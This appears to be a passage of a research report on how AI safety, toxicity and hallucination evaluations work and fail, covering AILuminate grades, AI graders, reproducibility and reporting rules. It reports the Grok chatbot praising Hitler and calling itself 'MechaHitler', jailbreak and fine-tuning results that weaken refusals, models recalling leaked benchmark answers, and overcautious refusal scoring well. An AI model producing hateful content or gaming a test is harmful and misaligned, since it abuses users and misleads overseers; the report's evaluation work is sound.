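| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's rate | Over 12% |

Relative grades are easy to understand, and MLCommons can raise the standard as models improve. But a model's grade can fall even if the model doesn't change. In this example, a model with 1.8% violating replies is Very Good, but it would be Fair if MLCommons adopted a better reference with a rate of 1%.

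The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness in one category. Suppose the categories are equal in size and a model gives violating replies to 18% of the hate prompts but to none of the others. Its overall rate of 1.5% would earn a Very Good, but its grade for hate would be Poor if the reference's rate on hate prompts was also 4%. A reader concerned about abuse therefore needs the grade for hate, which AILuminate reports separately. The test also counts only violations, so a model that refused every prompt would be graded Excellent.

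In February 2025, MLCommons (2025) released version 1.1 of AILuminate, which added French to the original English. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a separate jailbreak benchmark, also built by the consortium, that covers attacks using text alone or text with images. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models had a Good or Very Good grade on AILuminate under standard use, but that safety performance fell under deliberate attack for every model tested. This is the most direct evidence that a high pass rate on standard requests doesn't show how a model will respond to someone trying to provoke harmful content.

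### What a policy test can miss

A test that contains only forbidden requests can't detect abusive replies to ordinary ones. For example, it would miss a chatbot sneering at a user who asks for help with a tax return. Even if the developer added ordinary requests, the sneer might not count as a violation, because a policy can forbid harassment but allow mild contempt.

Stereotyping is also hard to detect from a single reply. A reference letter that describes a woman as warm and helpful is unobjectionable on its own. The bias appears only if the model writes many letters and keeps describing the men as brilliant. MLCommons left bias out of AILuminate because the test covers single exchanges, and detecting bias requires longer context or repeated interactions.

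Developers can fill some of these gaps with other tests. To measure political bias, Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same request, written from opposite political perspectives, and another Claude model checks whether the answers have similar depth and quality. A developer could use the same method to compare reference letters for men and women, or advice to people of different religions.

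OpenAI's estimate from ordinary conversations comes closer than the other policy tests to measuring unprompted abuse, because the labeller checks replies regardless of what the user asked for. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to add unnecessarily judgmental caveats, but gives no figure. Developers rarely measure a model's tone in this way. They could also run a toxicity classifier over replies to everyday requests, as the HELM team did, with little extra effort.

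### The Grok incident of July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also repeated antisemitic memes and criticised Hollywood's "Jewish executives", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) reported that, in one case, a user had asked it to identify a person in a screenshot. xAI deleted some of the posts and temporarily took the bot offline.

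xAI blamed an update that it had made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* explains, the update accidentally restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. These included instructions to reflect the tone of a post and not to be afraid of offending people. They were live for 16 hours.

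xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" in its apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk gave a different explanation in a 12 July post that Maginative reproduced. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

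Both explanations could be partly right. The model may have learned antisemitic material in training, and the instructions may have made the model more likely to repeat that material. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that Grok's training data included posts from X. He also said a single sentence in a chatbot's instructions can fundamentally change how it responds.

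Outsiders had little documentation to consult. In May 2025, after an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI promised to publish the bot's system prompt. But a published prompt shows only the instructions xAI intends Grok to follow, and in July old instructions reached the bot by another route. xAI had not published a model card with hate or harassment results for the version then running on X. It released Grok 4 on 9 July but did not publish that model's card until August.

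A conventional pre-release test would probably not have caught the problem, because xAI would have tested the model with the instructions it meant to use, and the instructions that triggered the posts came back later. A test of the whole system before the update went live would have had a much better chance. It would have needed ordinary requests as well as forbidden ones, because asking who is in a screenshot breaks no policy. Forbidden requests might still have revealed part of the problem, since Musk also described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", and harmful-content tests measure compliance.

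If Musk was right about the model itself, xAI might have found the weakness earlier by testing it with careless or hostile system prompts. Researchers had already done this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. xAI could also have run a toxicity classifier on Grok's posts as it wrote them. The classifier would probably have missed some of the memes, which relied on insinuation, but it could have raised an alarm within 16 hours without catching every post.

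## Can human raters or AI graders be trusted to score the answers?

Developers usually judge an AI grader by how often it agrees with people. But people disagree with each other, often about toxicity and sometimes about facts, so a grader can match one group of raters well and another badly. AI graders do well on clear cases and can often identify the worse of two models when the gap is large. They are less reliable for estimating how often a model fails, especially when failures are rare.

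### How raters' beliefs affect toxicity labels

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people in the US rate 15 social media posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The researchers didn't define toxicity for the raters because they wanted the raters' own opinions. They also asked the raters about their beliefs.

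Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). One of these posts asked why there was no white history month. Conservatives also tended to find the posts less offensive (−0.37), while raters who thought hate speech was harmful tended to find them more offensive (0.45). The raters' race made less difference, with Black raters giving the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters 3.59.

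The pattern reversed for posts in African American English, which conservatives and people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate as toxic. The raters' politics could therefore change which of two models looks more toxic, if one tends to express prejudice politely and the other writes in dialect.

Five posts of each kind is a small sample. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, which is closer to how researchers usually build a toxicity dataset. People with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings to the anti-Black posts.

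In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot and had 123 US raters judge the last reply in each. After dropping 19 raters for careless work, they had 104 ratings per conversation, whereas most projects collect three to five. The questions covered bias, misinformation, political content and other harms, so the results are about safety in general, not just toxicity.

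The majority of raters disagreed with in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. Using the experts' labels instead of the majority's would therefore raise the chatbot's measured rate of unsafe replies by 26 percentage points.

With a small panel, the verdict also depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen. If 40% of all possible raters would call a reply unsafe, a randomly chosen panel of three would have a majority for "unsafe" about 35% of the time, and a panel of five about 32% of the time. Hiring more raters reduces this error, but developers still have to choose whether the experts or the public should decide.

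### When raters disagree about facts

Raters agree much more about factual claims when someone has already found the evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two new annotators relabelled 50 claims using the passages the original annotators had relied on. All three sets of labels matched for 94% of the claims.

Agreement can be lower in conversations. New annotators in *VISTA* (2025) disagreed with a dialogue dataset's original factuality labels in 26.4% of turns. A few of these turns had originally been labeled unverifiable, but the new annotators could verify them from the earlier conversation.

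Sources can also conflict. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) searched the web for evidence on 3,180 claims and used GPT-4 to sort the documents. GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting documents for 611 claims (about 19%). Two careful raters who read different documents could reach opposite verdicts on such a claim.

Other claims are too vague to settle. In *FECT* (2025), raters checked AI-generated claims about customer service conversations. They could agree that a customer was satisfied if particular messages implied it, but not on claims about feelings or relationships that no message clearly supported. *VeriTrail* (2025) attributes some of its raters' disagreements to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in how they read the claim or the evidence.

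Raters may not even agree on which claims a text makes. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), three annotators marked the factual claims in 100 sentences, and all three found the same claims in only 65.

Asking users whether an answer seems right avoids these difficulties, but it measures how reliable the answer seems rather than whether it is correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* presents a questionnaire that 193 people used to rate chatbots' answers. Nobody checked the answers, so a fluent false answer could score well.

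### Items with more than one defensible label

Sometimes a single rater finds more than one label reasonable. "You people are unbelievable" could be an insult or a compliment, and a rater who sees only those words can't tell which. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It arises when an item lacks context or the definition of a term such as "toxic" is vague.

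Most studies make raters choose one label anyway, which can favour the wrong grader. Suppose 20 of 100 comments could be read either way, and raters who have to choose call all 20 harmless. Grader A also calls them harmless and doesn't recognise the other reading. Grader B recognises both readings but picks "toxic" when it can give only one label. Both graders match the raters on the other 80 comments.

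Grader A therefore agrees with the people on all 100 comments, while B agrees with them on only 80. But a moderator who wanted to remove anything that might reasonably be toxic should prefer B, because A would never flag the 20 ambiguous comments.

Guerdan and colleagues propose having human raters and AI graders record every label they find defensible. Evaluators then compare how often people include each label with how often the grader does. Whoever uses the grader, rather than the raters, can decide how to treat ambiguous items. A simpler alternative is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it.

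Evaluators can't recover this information from the forced choices alone. If 40% of people choose "toxic", and a share *β* of the others would also have accepted that label, the share who find it defensible is

0.4 + 0.6*β*.

This could be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on *β*.

The team tested its method on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency, with nine commercial models as graders. Choosing a grader by its agreement with forced choices gave results up to 31% worse than choosing by the fuller record. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Mistral Small was the best grader for toxicity but ranked seventh under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's. Evaluators who already have forced-choice labels don't need to start again, because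 collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having the full record.

The main weakness of these experiments is that Guerdan and colleagues had only forced choices from people. They simulated the fuller records by trying a range of values for *β* based on the AI graders' behaviour. The results show how badly the usual method can fail, but not how often it does. When *β* was below about 0.2, one measure that used the full spread of people's forced choices did nearly as well as the new method.

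### How well AI graders agree with people

Evaluators who use a language model as a grader give it the response, labelling instructions, and usually a stored answer, source or policy to compare the response with. They should also have people label a sample of the same responses to find out how often the grader is wrong.

AI graders have known biases. Length and style can sway them. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reviews research that found they can also favour a response because of its position in a pair or because they wrote it. The last bias is a concern when developers grade their own models, as OpenAI did when it used o3 to check GPT-5's answers. The FACTS Grounding test reduces the risk by averaging the verdicts of graders from three companies.

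Small changes in the instructions can also shift a score, as CIP's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* points out. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that graders were inconsistent from one run to the next even with the same instructions.

#### Hallucination

How well AI graders agree with people on factual questions depends heavily on the task. In *CAAFC* (2026), a language model chose the better of two pieces of evidence for a claim, and its choices almost always matched the majority of three people (Cohen's kappa was 0.979, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

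Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim is harder. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), human annotators checked the verdicts of VeriScore, an automatic method that compares claims with web search results. They confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. When the evidence came from Wikipedia instead, they confirmed 76% of the "supported" verdicts and 78% of the "unsupported" ones. These figures cover only claims on which the annotators agreed with each other, which were probably the easier ones.

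Different hallucination measures can also give very different rates for the same output. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compares six ways of detecting when a model recommends items that aren't in a catalogue. On the catalogue where each measure did worst, an AI grader's estimate of the hallucination rate was off by 7.5 percentage points, while the other five measures were off by between 28 and 53 points.

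The AI grader was less accurate on individual items than this suggests, because its 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other partly cancelled out in the overall rate. The people checking it could also see its verdicts, which probably made them agree with it more often.

A grader's measured accuracy also depends on the sample used to test it. Crayton tested an automatic grader on models' answers to questions about invented films, cities and scientists. The grader's F1 score was 0.92 on a balanced sample of 288 responses but 0.67 on a sample of 550 that contained many difficult ones. A developer could therefore make a grader look better by testing it only on easy responses.

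#### Toxicity

There is less evidence on toxicity, and a grader's agreement with humans is harder to interpret because it depends on whose labels the evaluator uses. In the study by Aroyo and colleagues, a grader that matched the majority of raters perfectly would have agreed with the experts only 66% of the time. So low agreement with one panel is weak evidence that a grader is bad, and a grader that agrees closely with that panel may still not suit a different audience.

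An automatic grader can also reflect some raters' views more than others'. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs. A developer could check for this by having several groups of raters label the same few hundred outputs and reporting the grader's agreement with each group.

### Correcting a measured rate

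Even a fairly accurate grader can make a rare problem look much more common than it is. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and hallucinates in 2% of them. The grader catches 90% of the hallucinated answers but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 18 answers correctly and 49 wrongly, for a measured hallucination rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
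|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The measured hallucination rate is 6.7% of all answers, more than three times the true rate. Only 27% of the flagged answers contain a hallucination. Yet the grader grades 94.9% of the answers correctly, which would look excellent in a system card.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. Let *θ* be the true rate, *s* the share of hallucinated answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate *m* is then

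*m* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*),

and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*) = (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

The correction recovers the true rate exactly in this example because *s* and *f* are known. In practice, a developer has to estimate them by having people check some of the answers, and a small error in *f* can badly distort the result. Estimating *f* at 7% instead of 5% would give an impossible corrected rate of −0.4%. This also happened in the study of recommendations, where one catalogue had only three hand-labelled examples of items that weren't in it, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

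Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty. If the grader has scored a very large number of answers, and people have checked *g* good answers and *h* hallucinated ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[(1 − *θ*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*g* + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*h*] / (*s* − *f*).

With 500 good answers and 10 hallucinated ones, the 95% margin of error in this example is about 2.2 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. If the developer ignored the grader and reported the share of hallucinations among 510 randomly chosen, hand-checked answers, the margin would be about 1.2 points.

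The grader is more useful when hallucinations are common. If the true rate were 30%, the same grader and the same number of hand-checked answers would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points, compared with 4.0 points for hand-checking alone. AI graders therefore help more on difficult tests such as HalluHard, where rates of 30% or more are common, than on tests of ordinary use, where OpenAI reports rates below 1%.

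Another method, PPI++, starts from the rate that people found and uses the grader's verdicts only to adjust it. In the 2% example, it would reduce the margin from 1.2 points to about 1.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that PPI++ was generally more dependable than the 1978 formula when graders were poor, although it needs hand-checked answers from each model.

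A low measured rate can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader that detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in conversations with transaction agents. If a grader caught 20% of hallucinated answers and never flagged a good one, a true rate of 5% would appear as 1%. A developer that reports a rate near zero therefore needs to report how many known hallucinations its grader caught.

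### When a grader is good enough to compare models

Comparing models is easier than measuring a rate if the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on each model. With the grader from the example, models with true rates of 2% and 4% would have measured rates of 6.7% and 8.4%. Both figures are much too high, and the second model no longer looks twice as bad as the first, but the ranking is correct.

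The ranking can reverse if the grader's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose the second model's style is easier to judge, so the grader wrongly flags only 2% of that model's good answers. The second model's measured rate would fall to 5.5%, and it would appear to hallucinate less than the first.

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind with real models, though on multiple-choice biology questions rather than a hallucination test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but an AI grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind because it was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler applied the 1978 correction and assumed that the grader's error rates were the same for both models, Gemma came out 33 points behind. PPI++ with separate hand-checked answers for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at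 about 15 points.

A grader's error rate can also vary between prompts, which can distort comparisons between them. In Crayton's balanced sample, the grader wrongly flagged between 1 of 38 and 7 of 21 acceptable responses, depending on the type of prompt, but these samples are so small that the variation could be due to chance. A larger comparison used 300 matched cases to test whether a follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge led to more unsupported claims than a neutral one. The estimated increase was 9.3 points with the grader's labels but 2.3 with Crayton's reference labels, and the confidence interval for the smaller estimate included zero. The reference labels came from another language model and may also be wrong, but labels from a third model also gave an increase of 2.3 points. In two other comparisons, the direction of the difference was the same under all three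 sets of labels.

A grader is therefore good enough to compare two models if the measured gap is clearly larger than any plausible difference in its error rates on them. This is hard to show for models that rarely hallucinate. In the example with true rates of 2% and 4%, the measured gap is 1.7 points. Even if people checked 500 good answers from each model, the difference between the two wrong-flag rates would be uncertain by about 2.7 points, so the developer couldn't rule out that grader errors had produced the whole gap.

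Even a much less accurate grader can detect a large gap. The AI grader in the study of recommendations misjudged a quarter of the items from Amazon's catalogue. According to the paper, these errors alone could not have produced a gap as wide as the one measured, 93.8% against 48.9%, but readers should treat the Amazon figure as a range rather than an exact rate.

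## Would another team get the same score?

To check a published hallucination or harmful-content rate, an outside team needs the same model version, system prompt, tools, reasoning effort, sampling settings, test questions and grader, including the grader's exact instructions. A change in any of these can move the result by several percentage points or more. Even with an identical setup, the team would probably get a slightly different number, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

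### What the second team has to copy

Developers often update a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. These rates are probably shares of all questions, with abstentions making up the rest, because they add up to 95% for one version and 96% for the other. However, the web version, *GPT-5 Sensitive Conversations*, describes SimpleQA as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers". Kalai and colleagues also ran a model called GPT-5 on these questions, and it got 44% of them wrong. Someone looking up GPT-5's hallucination rate on SimpleQA could therefore find 44%, 49% or 52%.

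The system prompt can affect a score more than the model version does. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based on reliable and unreliable sources, such as satirical news for the latter. When the system prompt asked for short answers, the models' resistance to misinformation dropped by up to 20%, a statistically significant drop for 11 of them, probably because a model needs space to explain why a question rests on a false story. Other instructions improve scores. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), three OpenAI models hallucinated on 30–50% of items by default but on 0–6% when told to abstain if they lacked support for an answer, though two of them then also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Claude Fable 5.1's system card shows that the claude.ai system prompt cut the model's failure rate on harmful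 content from 5.33% to 0.47%.

Web search can change both the hallucination rates and the gap between models. In the GPT-5 system card, o3's average hallucination rate on the FActScore biographies is 24.2% with browsing disabled and 5.7% with it enabled. The rates for gpt-5-thinking are 3.7% and 1.0%, so the gap shrinks from about 20 percentage points to under 5.

Reasoning effort probably explains why Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 4% in one report and 11% in another. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest effort setting, which accounts for most use, and its capability tests at the highest. Outside teams can't always use the same setting. Forlini reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing the change because the higher score came from an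 effort level that customers couldn't use.

A limit on output length can also affect the result. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests whether models invent software that doesn't exist. On some prompts, two reasoning models used all 16,384 tokens they were allowed without giving an answer. A team that counted these cases as abstentions would get a different rate from one that raised the limit and reran the prompts.

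The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next piece of text. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. A grader marked each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label varied across the five runs for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. The overall refusal rate changes less if changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) cites earlier findings that models hallucinate less when they stick to the most likely text than when they sample at random.

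Small changes to a test's wording can affect scores as much as new questions can. Le Jeune and colleagues presented the same false claims in a doubtful tone ("Could it be true that...") and a confident one ("I firmly believe that..."). The confident wording made models up to 15% less accurate at rejecting the claims, and 10 of the 17 models were significantly sensitive to tone.

Larsen also measured the effect of changing the grader. Llama 3.1 70B classified 83.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies as refusals, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same rules, classified 79.3% as refusals. The rules can change the result more than the grader does. Llama 3.1 70B marked 10.9% of the replies as partial help and 5.9% as full compliance, so the model's failure rate is 5.9% if partial help is acceptable and 16.8% if it isn't.

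### Same settings, different answers

Fixing every setting doesn't remove all the variation. At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most likely text, but 5% to 12% of Larsen's requests, depending on the model, got different labels across the five runs. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic and to inconsistency in the grader. The grader's inconsistency alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model.

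At higher temperatures, a model's replies to the same request can differ starkly. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeatedly sent the same harmful requests to the same models. When asked for the meanest possible comment about Asian students, one model produced both a reply telling the user to be ashamed and a reply calling the students an enemy and a danger to the nation.

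A developer that runs a test several times has to decide which result to publish. When OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and back, two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing. Choosing the best run could easily produce a change of this kind. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points better than the average. The change doesn't show that OpenAI chose a favourable run, and the company did go back to the worse figure.

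Teams that repeat a study often change it. Surana and colleagues call their test of the detoxification method DExperts a replication, but they generated one continuation per prompt instead of the usual 25. They also weakened the steering and added a repetition penalty that they don't list for their baseline run. They found no toxic continuations, which supports the method, but the repetition penalty may have contributed, and the result can't be compared with scores based on the worst of 25 continuations.

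### How big is the margin of error?

A test's questions are a sample of all the questions it could have included, so its score has a sampling error. Suppose a model hallucinates on 20% of 500 independent questions. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

When two models answer different questions, the margin on the gap between them is larger than the margin on either score, because both scores are uncertain. If the first model hallucinates on 20% of 500 questions and a second on 24% of a different 500, the gap is 4 points and its margin is about 5, so the models may be equally reliable. If both answer the same 500 questions, the margin depends on how many mistakes they share. The first model gets 100 questions wrong and the second 120. If they share 90 of those mistakes, the margin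 is about 2.5 points, and the second model is probably worse. If they share only 24, the margin is still about 5 points. Readers can't tell which case applies unless the developer publishes results for individual questions or a margin for the gap.

By this standard, the three-point rise in GPT-5's hallucination rate on SimpleQA is probably more than sampling error. The margin of error for the change is about 2 points, even if the two versions' mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict. The two-point fall in accuracy is less certain.

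A result of zero also has a margin of error. If a model's true rate of toxic replies is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 trials and a true rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a perfect score on 300 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 1%. The upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is approximately 3/*n*.

| Independent trials | 95% margin on a rate of 20% | Highest plausible rate after zero failures |
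|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 3% |
| 300 | 4.5 points | 1% |
| 500 | 3.5 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 1.1 points | 0.06% |

These limits apply only to requests like those in the test, and only if the grader misses nothing. OpenAI similarly warns that although Astra never tried to get around a restriction in some tests, this doesn't establish that it will respect restrictions elsewhere.

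### Many answers to the same question

Collecting many replies to each prompt doesn't make up for testing too few prompts. Suppose 10% of possible prompts always make a model write something abusive, and the rest never do. A team picks ten prompts at random and collects 30 replies to each. There is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten prompts triggers abuse. The team would then see 300 clean replies and might conclude that the true rate is below 1%.

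Real prompts aren't this extreme, but they do differ a lot. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 17 models answered the same prompts, and which prompt they were answering explained 34% of the variance in whether they hallucinated. If answers to the same question have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* answers, with *m* per question, are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 100 questions, five answers to each and a correlation of 0.34, the 500 answers are worth about 212. The margin on a 20% rate is then 5.4 points instead of 3.5. The true correlation is probably higher, because 34% reflects how far different models struggle with the same prompts, and a model should resemble itself more closely than it resembles other models.

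Repeating a request is still useful for showing how a model usually handles it. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Copyright requests were the least stable, with 89% of 112 prompts getting inconsistent labels, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen suggests that models are least consistent where it is unclear what counts as harm. A team with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more questions and repeat only enough of them to measure the variation between runs.

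### Leaked questions and private tests

Repeating a test doesn't remove every error, so another team could reproduce an inflated score exactly. If a test's questions and answers are online, they may end up in a model's training text, and the model can then recall the answers without becoming more reliable in general. Similarly, a model trained on the exact wording of a harmful request may refuse it but comply with a paraphrase.

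Keeping the questions private reduces leakage but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Google's researchers could correct wrong answers in SimpleQA because OpenAI had published it. Developers also make mistakes when running tests. Nearly three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its scores on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, because of a misconfiguration. Outsiders could have rerun HealthBench and noticed the discrepancy, but they couldn't have done this for OpenAI's hallucination test, which uses private conversations.

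Who holds the private questions also matters. Artificial Analysis and MLCommons don't sell the models they score, but when a developer holds the questions, outsiders have to trust it to keep them out of training. OpenAI describes some precautions for Astra, such as taking half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data.

An outside tester's private questions also don't stay entirely private when the model is closed, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. While Fraser and colleagues were running a harmful-content test on GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for "Political Campaigning". The test's requests for political persuasion had almost certainly triggered the warning. This kind of monitoring could also lead a developer to suspend a tester's account before the test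 is finished.

A compromise is to publish some questions and hide others. Le Jeune and colleagues released a public set of questions with the code to run them. *Phare*'s published results use that set, so other teams can repeat the tests. The project also has a private set, according to *Toward Secure Trustworthy AI*, a slide presentation about it. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones may have trained on the public set. But the public questions might also be easier, so testers should check whether models released before those questions were published show the same gap.

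Testers can also replace leaked questions, as Artificial Analysis did, but Campsie and colleagues point out that new tests interrupt comparisons with earlier models.

### Does a score survive changes to the model?

Even a reproducible score may not apply to a modified version of the model. Tang and colleagues support this point with an unreliable figure, a 21-fold increase in toxic content after fine-tuning. Their source is a study by Robust Intelligence (2024), a company that sold security for AI applications. In its press release, the company reported an increase of "over 22 times" in harmful responses, a broader category than toxic ones.

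Cisco, which later bought the company, describes the method in *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment*. The team sent 250 jailbreak prompts to Llama-2-7B and to three versions that Microsoft researchers had adapted for medicine, finance and law. The original gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the prompts, and the adapted versions to between 26.4% and 27.6%, about 17 times as many. The "22 times" figure is a ratio of odds (harmful replies divided by harmless ones), so it overstates the ratio of the rates.

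The original model's 1.6% rate comes from only four harmful replies out of 250, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 4%. That would make the increase anywhere from about 7-fold to 60-fold. "Harmful" covered illegal, immoral and unethical content as well as toxic language, and every prompt was an attempted jailbreak, so the study doesn't measure how often the models are abusive in ordinary use. The article also ends by promoting Cisco's product for testing models. The study is fair evidence that these three models were easier to jailbreak than the original, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes models 21 times more toxic.

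Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council provide better evidence. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on two general question-and-answer datasets, after removing anything related to safety. They repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. They then sent each model 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests that the models fulfilled, even though the training data was harmless.

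The size of the increase was much less predictable. In the most extreme case, the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. A developer that fine-tuned and tested a single model would not know whether it had used a lucky seed. Training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage, which suggests that the new content or style was mainly responsible. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) similarly found that just reformatting the answers in the training data could make a model safer or less safe.

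Fine-tuning can also change compliance and toxicity by different amounts. Fraser and colleagues used Perspective API to score the replies that fulfilled requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning raised the Mistral model's average toxicity, but the Llama model's changed much less, although it was fulfilling more requests. When a user asked for insults to use on a relative, the Mistral model wrote a list of abuse that scored 0.90, while the Llama model wrote a harmless sentence about the economy that scored 0.04. SORRY-Bench's grader counted both replies as fulfilling the request. Developers therefore can't adjust the original model's toxicity or harmful-content score by a standard amount to allow for fine-tuning.

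*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* found that models generally hallucinated less after being trained to follow instructions than they did straight after pretraining. Other fine-tuning, such as on legal documents, may not have the same effect, so a developer would need to test for it.

Developers also often compress a model, storing its parameters with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 2-bit compression made models more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit compression did. They loaded their own models in 4-bit form and did not test other levels.

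A new system prompt changes no parameters, but it can alter behaviour just as much, as the Grok incident showed. Anyone who modifies a model in these ways can run the original and the modified version on the same few hundred questions with the same grader. With 440 requests, the margin of error on each rate is at most 4.7 percentage points, which is narrow enough to detect a change as large as the one Cisco reported but too wide to detect a small one.

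## What must developers report, and what would an adequate report contain?

As of December 2026, the main EU and US rules on AI documentation don't require developers to measure hallucination or toxicity and publish the results. Some require developers to hand over whatever test results they have, usually to a regulator or a government customer. Developers therefore mostly decide what their public reports contain. Researchers have proposed several ways to improve these reports, and a team of two could already write a useful one.

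### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a "general-purpose" model, such as a large language model, on the EU market to keep technical documentation. Under *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, this must cover how they tested the model and "the results of its evaluation", and they must show it on request to national regulators or to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office has had full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An amendment in July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains,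 but it left the documentation duties unchanged.

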